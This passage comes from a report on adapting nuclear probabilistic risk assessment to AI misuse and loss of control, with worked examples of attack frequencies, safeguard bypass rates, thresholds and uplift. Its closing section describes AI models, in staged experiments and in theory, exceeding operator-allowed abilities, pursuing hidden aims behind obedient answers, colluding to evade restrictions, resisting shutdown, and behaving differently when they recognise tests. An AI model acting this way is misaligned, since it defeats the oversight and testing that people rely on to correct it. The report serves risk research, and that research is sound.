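In the running example, an analyst who starts at the attempt calculates the yearly rate of billion-dollar attacks as 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002. The 0.05 is the share of attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. An analyst who starts when an attacker gets past the safeguards calculates 10 × 0.02 × 0.01, which is also 0.002.

A risk model that starts from successful bypasses instead of attempts can give the same total, but it leaves out the safeguards. Suppose there are 10 successful bypasses this year and 10 next year. There may have been 200 attempts each year, with filters failing 5 percent of the time. But attempts may have doubled to 400 while better filters halved the failure rate to 2.5 percent. In that case the developer depends heavily on the new filters, since going back to the old ones would allow 20 bypasses a year. A regulator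 who sees only the number of bypasses cannot tell the two situations apart.

Starting at the attempt also reveals a kind of harm with no nuclear equivalent. If the AI model attracts new attackers or lets existing ones work faster, the number of attempts rises. With 400 attempts and the same safeguards, the frequency doubles to 0.004, even though every branch of the event tree has the same probability as before. An evaluator who measured only whether the model made each step of an attack more likely to succeed would report no added risk.

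For this reason Murray and colleagues divide the frequency into two numbers, the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. They reason that AI can both strengthen the incentive to attack and speed attackers up, and that experts will judge these effects better separately. The 200 attempts might be 50 attackers making four attempts each. Doubling either number gives 400 attempts, but the consequences may differ. If 50 less skilled attackers join and only 0.5 percent of their attempts succeed after getting past the safeguards, the frequency of billion-dollar attacks rises to 0.0025 a year. If the original 50 instead work twice as fast with no loss of skill, it rises to 0.004.

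The definition of an attempt has to be the same throughout the calculation. If each of the 200 attempts consists of five sessions with the model, an analyst could instead count 1,000 sessions a year. The safeguards would then fail in about 1 percent of sessions, and the number of bypasses would still be 10. Multiplying the 1,000 sessions by the 5 percent failure rate for whole attempts would give 50 bypasses, five times too many.

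Even careful modellers account for some failures in the frequency of attacks instead of in the event tree. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues sometimes assign a 100 percent success rate to the first stages of an attack, in which attackers study a target and gather their tools. Attackers who fail at those stages never launch an attack, so the modellers account for them by lowering the number of attempts per attacker. This is reasonable, but if AI helps mainly with preparation, the model will show more frequent attacks and an unchanged event tree.

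Frequencies are also harder to estimate than probabilities of success. When the same researchers gave nine cybersecurity experts one scenario, their estimates of how much AI would raise quantities such as the number of attackers and attempts varied much more than their estimates of its effect on the probabilities of success. Records of past attacks only partly help. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on noted that a database may record an incident without recording whether the attackers used AI. They also expected attacks without any AI to become hard to find, which would make it hard to establish a baseline for measuring any increase.

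### 560 combinations and nine models

An analyst who has chosen the attempt as the initiating event still needs a list of the kinds of attempt. Murray and colleagues list 560, each a combination of attacker, target and method. They classify attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. They take targets from the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors, and methods from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks.

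They then remove unrealistic combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target. They prefer attacks that have been common in the past and those in which AI would make a difference by adding skill, increasing the number of attacks or making something newly possible. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues also remove near-duplicates and scenarios in which they expect AI to make a negligible difference. They had to rework the attack methods too, because a category such as phishing (tricking people with fake messages) describes only one step of an attack.

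| Attacker's level | Scenarios modelled | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hobbyists) | Fraud by deceptive email | Firms with money or valuable data |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords; breaking into networks to sell the access | Firms with money or valuable data |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Firms with money or valuable data |
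| 4 | Sabotage of a small facility; sabotage of a large one | Energy, water, chemicals and similar infrastructure |
| 5 (the most capable states) | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form | Defence, government and communications |

The pairs at levels 3 and 4 let the modellers compare the same attack on small and large targets, and so estimate whether AI helps attackers move up to victims who were previously too well defended.

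The ratio of nine models to 560 combinations is a poor measure of coverage, because each model covers several sectors and a whole chain of steps. The gaps are more informative. The cyber report sorts targets into four broad groups but has no scenario for one of them, transport and emergency services. Six of the nine scenarios concern firms with money or valuable data. The preference for common attacks probably explains much of this. It also makes the set weakest on attacks that AI might make possible for the first time, although the modellers included some novel elements to offset that.

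Selecting scenarios differs from nuclear grouping in a more basic way. When an analyst puts 67 ways of losing coolant into a few groups, each group's frequency includes all its members, so the total covers everything on the list. A selected scenario's frequency includes only that scenario, so the total omits the attacks that Murray and colleagues pruned. The pruning rules also set no numerical limit on what the modellers may leave out, unlike the screen for aircraft crashes.

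### Searching by aspect

The three questions work for misuse because misuse has an attacker, but they are of little use for finding accidents in which an AI model does something harmful that nobody wanted. Wisakanto and colleagues' framework, PRA for AI, covers these accidents as well as misuse. They consider it impossible to enumerate all the ways AI could cause harm, so the framework gives assessors a structured way to sample them.

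The structure is a taxonomy that sorts an AI system's "aspects" into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge is what it knows about fields such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the tools, connections and surroundings that let it act. Impact domains are where harm would fall, whether on individuals, society or the living environment. Below the categories are four successively narrower levels, ending in individual hazards. The top three of the five levels are meant to give broad structural coverage. The entries in the bottom two are examples, and assessors have to add their own for the system they are assessing, using incident databases, specialists and lists of known attack techniques. For example, an assessor who sees phishing on one such list might add messages that an AI model tailors to each victim, as a hazard of the system's knowledge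 of psychology.

In the framework's bottleneck analysis, assessors take one aspect at a time, such as a capability, to its highest plausible level while keeping the others fixed. They look for the point at which new kinds of harm become possible. Impact domains are also aspects, so assessors can apply the same procedure to society. For example, they might hold the AI system's abilities constant and ask what would happen if people became much worse at telling true information from false. Existing models might then be able to do damage that they cannot do now. Raising one aspect at a time would miss harms that need two to rise together, so the framework includes a separate step for interactions.

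Assessors also consider competence and incompetence separately. A system can cause harm by succeeding at something people do not want, or by failing at something they do want. An agent that plans well but misunderstands a safety rule combines the two. Nuclear risk assessors similarly suppose that each component fails, but an AI component may also cause harm by working too well.

The drawback of this breadth is that the search produces hazards, most of which are lasting conditions rather than events. An assessor who finds that a system knows a great deal about pathogens still has to identify the event that turns the knowledge into harm and estimate how often it happens. The taxonomy also deliberately lets categories overlap so that hazards are not missed, which is sensible in a search, but anyone adding up frequencies would first have to remove the duplicates. Murray and colleagues describe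 the resulting choice of scenarios as systematic but potentially overwhelming. Their own list is short enough to quantify in detail, and an analyst could reasonably use the taxonomy's aspects to look for missing scenarios before applying the SaferAI method to the most important ones.

### The EU's four categories

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models another list to work from, consisting of four risk domains. It asks signatories to model systemic risks with state-of-the-art methods, though Jackson and colleagues observe that it does not define those methods. The four domains, as given by Murray and colleagues, appear below with an event that an analyst might count in each.

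| Domain in the Code | Possible initiating event | Main difficulty in counting |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | A group begins work on a weapon | Few known cases, and groups hide their work |
| Cyber offence | Someone launches an attack | Victims often do not notice or report it |
| Harmful manipulation | Someone starts a campaign to deceive people | No sharp line between persuasion and manipulation |
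| Loss of control | An AI agent takes an unauthorised action | Depends on how clearly its authority is written down |

The four domains organise the search for initiating events, which analysts still have to identify within each domain. All nine SaferAI models fall under the second domain. Murray and colleagues intend their method to work for all four, but make no such claim for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. The aspects in PRA for AI also cover those harms, but are less precise.

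The domains also overlap. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without permission belongs under both loss of control and cyber offence, and a deceptive email may be both manipulation and the start of a cyberattack. An analyst who wants a total must assign each sequence to one domain by a fixed rule, for example by its initiating event. A developer may also assess all four domains carefully without looking for risks outside them, a danger that the NRC's staff saw in predefined lists.

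### What a partial list is worth

The workshop participants thought that many current methods give lower bounds. According to Jackson and colleagues, a lower bound can still help people find the most important routes to harm or compare remedies, but it is poorly suited to setting thresholds or giving assurance that a system is safe. They also report that there are no objective criteria for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Even cybersecurity, which has established lists of attacks, has only partial coverage, and loss of control has no historical cases from which to build such a list.

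Suppose a regulator set a limit of 0.01 a year on billion-dollar attacks for one developer's products. The developer in the example exceeds the limit, with a total of 0.012 for its hosted and open-weight models. Adding the missing scenarios could only raise the total, so the incomplete list is enough to reach a decision, provided the listed estimates are sound. With the hosted model alone, the total is 0.002. That is below the limit, but the regulator cannot conclude that the developer complies, because unlisted attacks could easily add another 0.008.

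Analysts can add an explicit allowance for what the list misses. Wisakanto and colleagues call for "ample buffer" in the assessment for risks that nobody is aware of or understands, but it is hard to decide how much is ample. One crude starting point is the finding that the NRC's models missed 30 percent of significant accident precursors. If an AI list missed the same share of risk, the analyst would divide the total by 0.7, and 0.002 would become about 0.0029. An AI list probably misses more, because the NRC finding concerned plants with decades of records. A share of precursors is also not the same as a share of risk.

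Two teams that list scenarios separately could estimate how many they have both missed. Suppose one lists 30 scenarios, the other lists 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team then found 40 percent of the first team's scenarios. If it found the same share of all scenarios, there are 50, of which the teams have found 38 and missed 12. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The teams' estimate would tend to be too low, since people who have read the same papers think of the same attacks, and it would not measure how serious the missing scenarios are.

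The NRC's advisers proposed a more practical approach to reactor designs that engineers do not yet understand well, in which the route to a licence includes extra testing and monitoring, as with a prototype. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a limited group and record every incident that fits none of its scenarios. If 10 of the first 100 incidents fit no scenario, the developer has some evidence for the size of the allowance. Such a trial would still reveal little about rare disasters, or about attackers who wait for the full release.

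### Events at a constant rate

To turn a yearly frequency into a probability, an analyst has to make an assumption about when events occur. Nuclear analysts usually assume that initiating events arrive independently and at a constant rate, so the chance of one tomorrow is the same whether the last one happened yesterday or ten years ago. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of at least one event in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). For the loss of outside power, with λ = 0.03, this gives 3 percent for one year and 26 percent for ten.

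The assumption that initiating events are memoryless, meaning that their probability doesn't depend on what happened before, has critics within nuclear engineering. In *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, a paper for a conference in July 2026, Kee and Cheng object to it and to the long-run averages used with it, because a real plant operates for a limited time and its condition changes whenever crews test, repair or remove equipment. They propose simulating the plant's history one event at a time. Each failure, storm or repair would have a date and a description, and would change the probabilities of later events. Many runs would give the analyst a distribution of the time to an accident instead of a single yearly frequency.

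The change would not always make plants look more dangerous. Kee and Cheng argue that tests and inspections reveal most shared faults before an emergency, so standard models exaggerate the chance that several backups fail together. They also concede that their approach would require a great many simulations to capture rare accidents, repair and maintenance data, much of which standard databases lack, and new regulatory criteria, because the present ones rest on CDF and LERF.

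The case against assuming a constant rate is stronger for AI. If attempts to misuse the hosted model start at a rate of 200 a year and double every six months, there will be about 433 in the first year and 1,730 in the second. With the other probabilities unchanged, the frequency of billion-dollar attacks would be 0.0043 in the first year and 0.017 in the second, so a developer could meet an annual limit of 0.01 in the first year and exceed it in the second without changing the model. It is also misleading to describe the original frequency of 0.002 a year as one disaster every 500 years, because the product may be on sale for only six months. At that frequency, the expected number of disasters over six months is 0.001, and the next model will need its own estimate.

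A record with no attacks is less reassuring for the same reason. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on their frequency. If the rate had been constant through ten years without an attack, an analyst could be 95 percent confident that it was below about 0.3 a year. That limit is loose, and it applies to the years before capable AI models were widely available. If the models raise the rate, an analyst cannot estimate the increase from the earlier record.

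Bypasses are even less evenly spaced than attempts. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak for the hosted model, and the safeguards fail half the time for one month and 0.9 percent of the time for the other 11. The average failure rate is still 5 percent and the year still has 10 bypasses, but more than eight of them happen in that one month. An analyst working with the yearly average would have no reason to look at how quickly the developer responds. If the developer repaired the fault in three days, the year's total would fall to fewer than three bypasses, and the frequency of billion-dollar attacks would fall to about 0.0005.

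## Which outcomes to count, and in what units

An analyst has to choose where an event tree stops. The tree in the cyberattack example stopped at an attack that does more than a billion dollars of harm, but it could have stopped earlier, when an attacker got past the safeguards, or later, after adding up the losses of the victims' customers. Nuclear analysts faced the same choice and usually stop at a damaged core. Their reasons for stopping there can help analysts judge the possible end states for AI.

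### Why core damage works

The NRC is ultimately concerned with deaths among the public, and Siu and colleagues describe its two numerical goals. For people living near a plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of prompt death that Americans already face, and the plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer. If one American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal limits a neighbour's yearly risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to one in two million. Core damage frequency (CDF) stands in for the cancer goal and large early release frequency (LERF) for the prompt-death goal.

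Core damage has a physical definition that analysts can tie to an instrument reading. A 1990 NRC study counted a pressurised-water reactor as damaged once the water fell to the top of the fuel with no refill expected soon. For a boiling-water reactor, the threshold was two feet above the bottom of the fuel. Other analysts have used temperature or the oxidation of the fuel's metal casing. The choice seldom changes the result much, because an accident bad enough to uncover the fuel usually goes on to melt it. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between uncovering and melting.

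Nearly all large releases also follow core damage, since the core holds most of the radioactive material that could escape quickly. The main exception is spent fuel in storage pools. But core damage does not always lead to a large release. The damaged core at Three Mile Island released about 0.55 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, while Chernobyl released about 1.2 million. Recent estimates for American plants average about 50 in a million per reactor-year for CDF and 4 in a million for LERF, so roughly one core-damage accident in twelve would lead to a large early release. A regulator who knows that ratio, even approximately, can work with core damage, the earlier event.

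Finally, an analyst can estimate CDF from the plant's equipment and crew, without modelling anyone outside the fence.

### Candidates for AI

| Candidate | Would observers agree that it had happened? | Does catastrophic harm pass through it? | Can analysts estimate it without modelling victims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Yes, if anyone detects the theft | Only harm done with stolen models | Yes |
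| An agent running outside its operators' authority | Only with written limits and a deadline for stopping it | All loss of control, little misuse | Mostly |
| A completed attack plan in an attacker's hands | Specialists may disagree about whether it would work | Much deliberate misuse | Mostly |
| A crossed capability threshold | Yes, once developers have fixed the tests | Nearly all | Yes, but it has no useful frequency |

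Theft of weights is the outcome most like core damage in form, because a copy either exists outside the developer's control or does not. Security engineers can estimate the chance of theft from the developer's network, staff and physical security. But counting thefts leaves out misuse of the hosted model. Suppose thieves copy the model once in 20 years on average, then make 200 attempts with the copy over the following year, without safeguards. That adds 0.05 × 200 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.002 billion-dollar attacks a year, as many as misuse of the hosted model causes, so a developer that counted only thefts would miss half of its risk. The measure does not apply to a developer that publishes its weights.

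An agent that acts outside its operators' authority, and that they cannot promptly stop, is a loss of control by definition, so all harm of that kind passes through this event. "Promptly" is vague, but a developer could make it precise by choosing a time, much as reactor analysts settled a similar question by choosing a water level. The developer might count any agent that is still acting an hour after an operator orders it to stop, or that breaks its limits for a week without anyone noticing. Logs would supply some data, as would rehearsals in which staff try to shut down an agent instructed to resist. But nobody has an equivalent of the one-in-twelve ratio, so the share of these events that would lead to a catastrophe might be one in ten or one in ten million.

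Each completed attack plan corresponds roughly to one successful bypass, and the hosted model has ten of those a year. Developers can hire people to extract plans from the model and ask specialists to grade them. But specialists may disagree, and for many plans the only conclusive test would be to carry out the attack. Counting plans also becomes less useful as AI models do more of the work themselves, because an agent can find and exploit a flaw without giving anyone a plan.

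Many developers already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than training compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. But a capability is a lasting condition, which is a problem for an end state just as it was for an initiating event. Once the hosted model has crossed the threshold, the count stays at one whether the developer doubles its filters or switches them off. Core damage frequency (CDF), in contrast, rises whenever a crew takes a generator out of service.

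Analysts can also use a smaller harm as a surrogate for a larger one. If 5 percent of successful attacks cause more than $100 million of harm and 1 percent cause more than $1 billion, attacks above the lower threshold are five times as frequent. Across 20 developers like the one in the example, analysts would see an attack above $100 million about every five years and one above $1 billion about every 25. However, analysts need data from victims to use this surrogate, and the ratio of five could change if AI made a new kind of attack possible.

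None of these outcomes can serve as fully as core damage does in nuclear risk models, because harm from AI does not all pass through one physical condition. A developer would need at least one surrogate for each main route to harm, such as thefts of model weights, agents that operators fail to stop in time, and successful attacks above a modest size.

### What the laws count

Standards differ on whose harm belongs in a risk assessment. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, with ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that concerns the probability and severity of harm. A company that follows only ISO 31000 could list a fatal accident and a missed sales target in the same risk assessment. The American laws on frontier AI are closer to Guide 51.

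California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

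In the cyberattack example, the oversight condition may exclude a billion-dollar loss if criminals direct the attack themselves and use the model as a tool. An analyst working to SB 53 would need another branch in the tree for the chance that the model acted without meaningful oversight. If that chance were 0.3, the frequency for the hosted model would fall from 0.002 to 0.0006 a year, although the victims' losses would be the same.

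SB 53 attaches no probability to "foreseeable and material", and Jackson and colleagues observe that it largely leaves the details of risk assessment undefined. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include thefts of weights and losses of control, but only those that cause death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert its controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This requirement is the closest the law comes to a surrogate metric.

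The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the basis of agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

### Exceedance frequency and expected damage

An exceedance frequency is the number of times per year that harm is expected to exceed a given size. A single threshold gives one point on a curve of these frequencies, and an analyst can calculate as many points as the data allow. The hosted model in the example has 0.2 successful attacks a year.

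| Size of harm | Share of successful attacks | Frequency per year | Average gap | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful attack | 1 | 0.2 | 5 years | 86% |
| Above $100 million | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 years | 10% |
| Above $1 billion | 0.01 | 0.002 | 500 years | 2% |

The rows overlap. An attack that does $3 billion of harm counts in all three, so adding 0.01 and 0.002 would count it twice. The last column assumes a constant rate.

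Expected annual damage reduces the curve to a single sum of money. Suppose successful attacks below $100 million cost $5 million on average, those between $100 million and $1 billion cost $300 million, and those above $1 billion cost $3 billion. The average successful attack then costs 0.95 × 5 + 0.04 × 300 + 0.01 × 3,000, or about $47 million. At 0.2 successful attacks a year, expected damage is about $9 million a year, which an insurer or economist can compare with the price of better filters.

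Nearly two-thirds of the $9 million comes from the rarest attacks, whose average size is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If the worst attacks cost $30 billion on average instead of $3 billion, expected damage would rise to about $63 million a year, while both exceedance frequencies would stay the same. Exceedance frequencies are therefore steadier, but the frequency of attacks above $1 billion doesn't change when those attacks become ten times larger. Adding a threshold at $10 billion would reveal part of the change.

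### The bands in PRA for AI

In their PRA for AI, Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to place each scenario in one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood bands instead of estimating a frequency directly.

| Severity level | Deaths, at least | Reference example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | The September 11 attacks |
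| 4, devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war |

The steps between levels grow from a factor of 20 to about 140, which Wisakanto and colleagues intend to reflect how harm can cascade through society. Parallel scales cover money, unemployment, the environment, international conflict and social disorder. At the three lowest levels, one death is ranked equal to $10 million of damage. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion imply a different rate, $20 million per casualty.

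Likelihood bands describe the chance of the outcome within a stated period, such as one year or five, and most span a factor of ten. A grid then converts each pair of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. For the hosted model, a loss of $1 billion falls in severity level 2, which runs from $200 million to $7 billion. A chance of 1 in 500 over one year falls in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Together they have a risk level of 4.

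With broad bands, the risk level can stay the same despite a good deal of error in the estimates. If the true chance were 1 in 200, the level would still be 4. Broad bands also hide changes that matter to a developer. Better filters that cut the chance from 1 in 500 to 1 in 900 would leave the level at 4. Scenarios that share a level can also differ widely. Expected deaths vary about fortyfold across the level 4 cells when calculated from the lower limits of severity and likelihood in each cell.

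The assessment ends in a report card, which gives each group of system characteristics the highest risk level of any scenario in it. The headline figure is the highest level on the card. Wisakanto and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would let many mild scenarios dilute a severe one. But a maximum does not add risks together either. A developer with ten separate scenarios like the billion-dollar attack would score 4, the same as a developer with one. With ten, the chance of a disaster would be nearly 1 in 50 a year, which is level 5 on the grid. A nuclear analyst would have added the ten frequencies. The assessors also produce a table of how many scenarios fall in each cell of the grid, so a careful reader can notice the difference.

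### Harm without an incident

Suppose that criminals use AI to commit 10,000 frauds a year, each costing its victim $100,000. The total is $1 billion a year, but no single fraud comes near $100 million, so the frauds would not change the exceedance frequencies in the table above or meet the single-incident test in SB 53. They would be included in expected annual damage and in an exceedance frequency for the whole year's losses, which insurers often calculate alongside the one for single events.

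That remedy works when someone can add up the harm in money or lives. PRA for AI also has assessors map scenarios to slow or systemic damage in six areas: social ties, the economy, critical infrastructure, government, the environment and public health. The severity scale includes a count of people out of work for a year or more, starting at 300, so it can capture gradual job losses. A decline in public trust has no comparable unit. Assessors can describe it and place it in a severity band, but two teams would have little reason to choose the same band. For such harms, a trend in a repeated survey is probably more informative than a frequency.

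### Thresholds, and what to divide by

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated risk that an organisation or regulator will accept. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier AI companies did not appear to have clear thresholds. Under the template they offered, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They left both figures for companies, regulators and the public to settle, because the choice depends on how people weigh harms against benefits, how much they will spend on safeguards and how cautious they want to be when estimates are uncertain.

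Other industries have settled on numerical risk thresholds. In Britain, the yearly risk of death that a nuclear plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours.

The aviation figure of one in a billion hours applies to each type of failure. Regulators began with a target of one catastrophic accident in ten million hours from all system failures together, assumed about a hundred types of failure, and gave each an equal share. The figure therefore depends on a list of failures that engineers believe to be reasonably complete. No AI developer has such a list, so none could divide a total this way.

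Dividing risk by use suits aircraft, because an extra hour of flight exposes the passengers to an extra hour of risk, but it may not suit AI. Suppose people have ten billion conversations a year with the hosted model. Its billion-dollar attacks, at 0.002 a year, then occur at a rate of two in ten trillion conversations, which makes the model look thousands of times safer than the aviation rule demands. If ordinary use grew tenfold and the attackers did nothing new, the rate would fall tenfold, but the number of attacks would stay the same. The victims of a cyberattack need not have used the model. Dividing by use makes sense only for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice.

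A rate per model-year, meaning one model in service for one year, is useful for comparing models, but a developer could meet a limit on that rate while running ten models at once. A limit per developer would cover all ten, though two companies that merged would have to fit the same activity under one limit instead of two. The best main figure is probably the frequency per calendar year for everything one developer trains, uses and releases, because the developer can control it. A regulator also needs the frequency for all developers combined. If billion-dollar attacks occurred at a rate of 0.002 a year for each of twenty developers, and no attacks overlapped, the combined rate would be 0.04 a year, and the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 33 percent.

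Nuclear regulators use both per-reactor and national figures. The guidelines apply to each reactor, but Siu and colleagues also add up the estimates for individual plants. They put the frequency of core damage anywhere in the United States at about 0.005 a year, or a 5 percent chance in ten years, if the plants don't change. The equivalent figure from 1990s studies was twice as high.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers use a risk threshold mainly to set capability thresholds, which they can test more reliably, rather than to decide each release directly. Suppose the limit is 0.01 billion-dollar attacks a year. The hosted model would reach it if attackers who got past the safeguards succeeded 10 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, since 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01. The developer would set the capability threshold at the test result that corresponds to a 10 percent success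 rate. The developer could use the same calculation to work out how strong the safeguards must be beyond that threshold. If they failed in 1 percent of attempts instead of 5 percent, the frequency would return to 0.002 attacks a year.

Some people reject numerical limits for the worst outcomes. Jackson and colleagues describe work that draws on the treaties against chemical and biological weapons and treats certain risks as intolerable at any probability. This rule is easier to apply to an act, such as releasing a weapon design, than to an accident, because a developer can reduce an accident's probability but seldom bring it to zero.

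### Absolute risk and uplift

Absolute risk is the total frequency of a harm. Uplift is the increase an AI system causes over some baseline, and Koessler and colleagues' template uses uplift. The two can differ greatly. Suppose the 200 attempts a year would take place even without the hosted model, that attackers using other tools succeed 0.5 percent of the time, and that attackers whom the safeguards stop go back to those tools.

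| | Calculation | Billion-dollar attacks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 200 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 0.01 |
| With the model, attackers whom it refuses | 190 × 0.005 × 0.01 | 0.0095 |
| With the model, attackers who get through | 10 × 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Total with the model | 0.0095 + 0.002 | 0.0115 |
| Uplift | 0.0115 − 0.01 | 0.0015 |

As with the open-weight model, the decision to release depends on the smaller figure, 0.0015, and spending on society's defences depends on the larger, 0.0115. The 0.002 figure covers all attacks that involved the model, a quarter of which would have happened without it. If a regulator limited the total to 0.01, society would already have been at the limit before the model existed. SB 53 includes a baseline of sorts, since it excludes risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

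Calculating uplift for attacks requires a success rate for attackers without AI. For loss of control, the corresponding baseline is zero, because without AI there is no AI system to escape its operators' control. Uplift therefore equals absolute risk, and a percentage increase is undefined because it would mean dividing by zero. SaferAI's researchers start their cyber models from the record of attacks without AI and estimate how AI would change it, but loss of control has no such record.

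The consequences of a loss of control have baselines, because power cuts and thefts happen without AI. An analyst can ask how many more a loss of control would cause. A developer can also compare a new model with its previous one, but if the previous model's risk is poorly understood, a small difference between the two is not evidence that the new model's risk is low.

### Whether to state a number

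The main objection to figures like 0.002 is that nobody has validated a method for producing them. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that a numerical limit may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. Readers can also trust a precise-looking figure more than the guesses behind it justify.

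Nuclear risk figures gained credibility mostly through checks on their parts. According to Siu and colleagues, the NRC compared analysts' assumed component failure rates with operating records and found them generally consistent. A comparison of whole safety systems found reasonable agreement for four of five types and had too little data on the fifth. Early analysts used expert judgment to estimate how often initiating events occur, and statistics later showed that these estimates were too high.

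The final number is much harder to check. American reactors have had one core-damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, which is compatible with any core-damage frequency between about 1 and 80 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The plants' own estimates average 5 in 100,000, and the record would fit an average ten times higher just as well. The published uncertainty ranges typically leave out doubts about the models themselves, even though the high estimate is often ten or more times the low one.

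In the AI example, the developer could check the number of attempts and the failure rate of its safeguards, but not the other two probabilities. Its own record would provide only a weak test of the total frequency. The chance of no billion-dollar attacks in ten years is 98 percent if the true frequency is 0.002 a year, and still 82 percent if it is ten times higher. Pooling the records of 20 such developers would provide a much stronger test. The chances of no attacks would then be 67 percent and 2 percent, provided the developers share no attacks and the rates stay constant.

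Wisakanto and colleagues respond to the objection with broad bands, which avoid false precision but still make assessors commit to an estimate. Bands make a claim more modest, but they add no evidence, and an assessor can choose the wrong band as easily as the wrong number. When team members still disagree after discussion, the framework keeps the highest well-justified estimate to guard against underestimation. The NRC's advisers have long warned against building caution into the estimate itself. They think analysts should aim for realism and regulators should add caution when they decide. If both add caution, nobody can tell how much the final decision contains.

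Publishing the number for each step of an estimate, as well as the total, also lets experts see where they disagree. Suppose one expert thinks that the safeguards fail 5 percent of the time and that 2 percent of the attackers who get through succeed. Another thinks that the safeguards fail half the time but only 0.2 percent of those attackers succeed. Both arrive at 0.002 a year, so they would appear to agree if they published only the total or the word "low". Publishing the steps shows that they disagree tenfold about the safeguards, which a developer can test within weeks.

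A ranking of risks can be right even when the totals are wrong. In the example, the open-weight model causes an estimated 0.01 attacks a year that do a billion dollars of harm, and the hosted model causes 0.002. Both estimates use the same probabilities that an attack succeeds and that it does that much harm. If those probabilities are ten times too high, both totals are wrong, but the open-weight model still has five times the risk. Siu and colleagues similarly argue that the change in a reactor's CDF from a proposed modification is less sensitive to many uncertainties than CDF itself, because the same model produces the figures before and after.

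The ranking is protected only against errors that both figures share. If the people who misuse the open-weight model are less skilled and succeed 0.2 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, the frequency for that model drops to 0.001 and the ranking reverses. A ranking also doesn't help a regulator who has to apply a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to treat risk thresholds as one consideration among several, and to rely on them more only if the estimates improve.

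## Published models of loss of control

A model of misuse can start from attackers, because police, insurers and security firms have some record of what they do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that threat modelling usually assumes such an adversary. Loss of control needs no outside attacker, since an agent could begin to act outside its authority during an ordinary task for its own developer. An analyst therefore has no attackers to count and no baseline rate to adjust.

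Experiments cannot supply the rate either, because nobody can safely let a real loss of control happen. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead describes failures staged in closed environments. In these scenarios, an AI model could extend its own abilities beyond what its operators allowed, undermine other agents, pursue a hidden aim while giving obedient answers, or join other systems in getting round a restriction. The paper reports a correlation of 0.84 between the risk scores of 13 frontier models and how often each model failed in the scenarios. Such a score can help rank models, but the failure rates are per staged scenario, and nobody knows how many comparable situations arise in a year of ordinary use.

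Safeguards are also harder to assess. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to avoid the clean-up, whereas an AI system with conflicting aims might work against the people trying to stop it. A diesel generator that fails two tests in a hundred will probably fail about as often in an emergency, because it cannot distinguish a test from an emergency. An AI system that can recognise a test may pass it and then behave differently, so a good test record is weaker evidence of how the system will behave outside tests.

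It is also unclear whether loss of control is an event. For AI that a developer uses internally, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes loss of control as a spectrum. Under either definition, an analyst still has to choose the point at which a sequence counts as having reached the end state.

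### A fault tree for superintelligence

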